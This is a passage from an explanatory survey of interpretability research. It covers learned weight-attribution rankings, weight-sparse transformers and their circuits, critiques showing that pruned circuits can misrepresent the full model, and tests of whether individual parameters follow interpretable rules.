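Measuring weights one at a time misses the ways in which they interact. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, instead train a score for every unit, which can be a component, an edge or a single weight. Each training step works as follows:

1. Choose a random budget k, the number of units to keep.
2. Give unit i a mask value σ(s_i + c), where s_i is its score and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Choose c so that the mask values add up to k.
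3. Run the model with each unit partly replaced. A mask value of 1 leaves the unit alone and a value of 0 replaces it completely.
4. Adjust the scores to reduce the loss.

For example, if the scores are 2, 1, −1 and −2 and the budget is 2, then c is 0 and the mask values are 0.88, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.12. Because the budget changes at every step, the scores have to work for both small and large selections. This produces a single ranking in which every larger selection contains all the smaller ones, which is why the method is named after wooden nesting dolls.

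The method leads the edge-level ranking of the MIB circuit benchmark, with an average CPR score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the next entry. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that CPR has weaknesses, so they also measure how often small circuits give the right answer. On that measure, their method was better than integrated gradients for some kinds of unit and slightly worse for others.

They also tested it on the harder toy network of Olah and colleagues, with the matrix into the 16 dimensions fixed at random values. The learned scores identified working weights far better than size, ERA, TWERA or joint activity did. When Arora and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring weights, the loss fell below that of the complete network, because the harmful weights ranked lowest. A gradient-based method recovered the nonzero entries of A even better, but ranked the interference weights less well.

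So far this result covers 16,384 weights. Computing the 331 million scores needed for the one-layer language model is perhaps possible, but computing 10¹⁴ would not be.

### Training models with mostly zero weights

Another approach is to prevent most interference during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code and set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero after every update. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

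This also makes most virtual weights exactly zero. Suppose a neuron writes to two of 2,000 stream coordinates and a later neuron reads from two, all chosen at random. The chance that they share a coordinate is about 0.2%, and if they don't, the virtual weight between them is zero. A nonzero product can still be useless, though, and Gao and colleagues found that some concepts remain spread over nodes that also do other work. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* is therefore a little too strong in describing the method as a way to be sure that the interactions "have no interference weights".

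To find the circuit for a task, Gao and colleagues learned which nodes' activations they could replace with averages without raising the loss above a target. A node here is a neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a single read from or write to the stream. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

One circuit decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In it, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. A later head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal. The circuit's main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the task uses nine of them.

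Another circuit counts nested brackets by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the text. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long lists, because more tokens dilute the average. The full model did fail in this way, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is much better evidence for an explanation than the circuit's small size.

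The main drawback of these models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Nobody has yet scaled them past tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps between their activations. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark changed the ordinary model's answer as expected. They suggest that such pairs could help researchers study interference weights in ordinary models, but these results are preliminary.

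### Small circuits that misrepresent the model

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the work with two-layer models trained on short stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits, but four tests showed that these circuits often did not work the way the full model did.

The first test used a nonsense task. After a sentence such as "when leo went to the woods," the circuit had to predict "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. The pruning method found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The circuit for the sensible version of the task, predicting "he" or "she", had about ten nodes. Because the method can find a small circuit for a task the model never learned, it can also find a false explanation of the model's real abilities.

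In the second test, one head attended strongly to the name in the full model, but in the circuit it attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because pruning had kept only value nodes that respond to names. In the third test, some nodes changed function. One responded to male names in the full model, but in the circuit it responded to female names, with the opposite sign.

The fourth test used sentences such as "when rita was at the house, alex hugged her", always with one male and one female name. The model could choose the pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite gender to the second. On sentences with two names of the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, so it must have mostly used the first rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of the circuits from those 77 runs were almost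 always wrong on the same-gender sentences, so they had used the second rule.

Normalisation explains part of the problem. A small circuit writes only a weak signal to the stream, but the whole stream is now small too, and the final normalisation divides by its size, so the weak signal has a strong effect on the logits. When Drori held the normalisation scales at the full model's values, the circuits became much larger. This made them behave more like the full model on the new sentences in one case and less like it in another.

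Drori concludes that the pruning method is at fault, not necessarily sparse training. Drori also replaced the discarded nodes with zeros, while Gao and colleagues used averages, which may give more faithful circuits. A commenter on Drori's post suggests a stricter test, in which an adversary may restore any of the discarded nodes to make the loss as high as possible. A circuit that works only because a particular set of nodes was removed would fail this test.

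The same concern applies to Matryoshka attribution, which also chooses units by how well the reduced model performs. It is less serious for Turner and colleagues' pruning results, because they ranked weights by their effects in the complete model and then tested the selection on general text, so the ranking could not benefit from the removal of other weights.

### Testing one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid the problem by leaving the rest of the model in place. They remove one stored MLP weight, find the tokens where the predictions change most, and ask a language model to write a short rule for when the weight matters. One such rule is that the current token is "import" or "from".

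They then test the rule by restoring the weight on only some tokens. Restoring it only where the rule applies should recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else should recover at most 25%. The rule may apply to no more than half of all tokens, because a rule that always applied would recover all the lost performance without explaining anything.

The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights that passed on the text used to write the rules, and the percentage that passed reliably on ten new samples of text.

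| Model | Original text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories (Drori) | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, short stories (Drori) | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 0.4% |

On the original text, Pythia-70m seems to have a fair number of interpretable weights, but almost none of their rules work on the new text. For the sparse models, a substantial share of the rules still work there. This result supports sparse training and doesn't rely on the pruning method that Drori criticised. The percentages depend on which language model writes the rules, but the ranking was the same with all four that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried.

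These rules describe when a weight matters but not what it does. They also refer only to nearby tokens, so a weight that responds to meaning or to a distant part of the text would fail the test even if it had a clear function. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested stored weights, but the same procedure would work for a virtual weight that a researcher can remove on its own, such as the one from "IN" to "utions".
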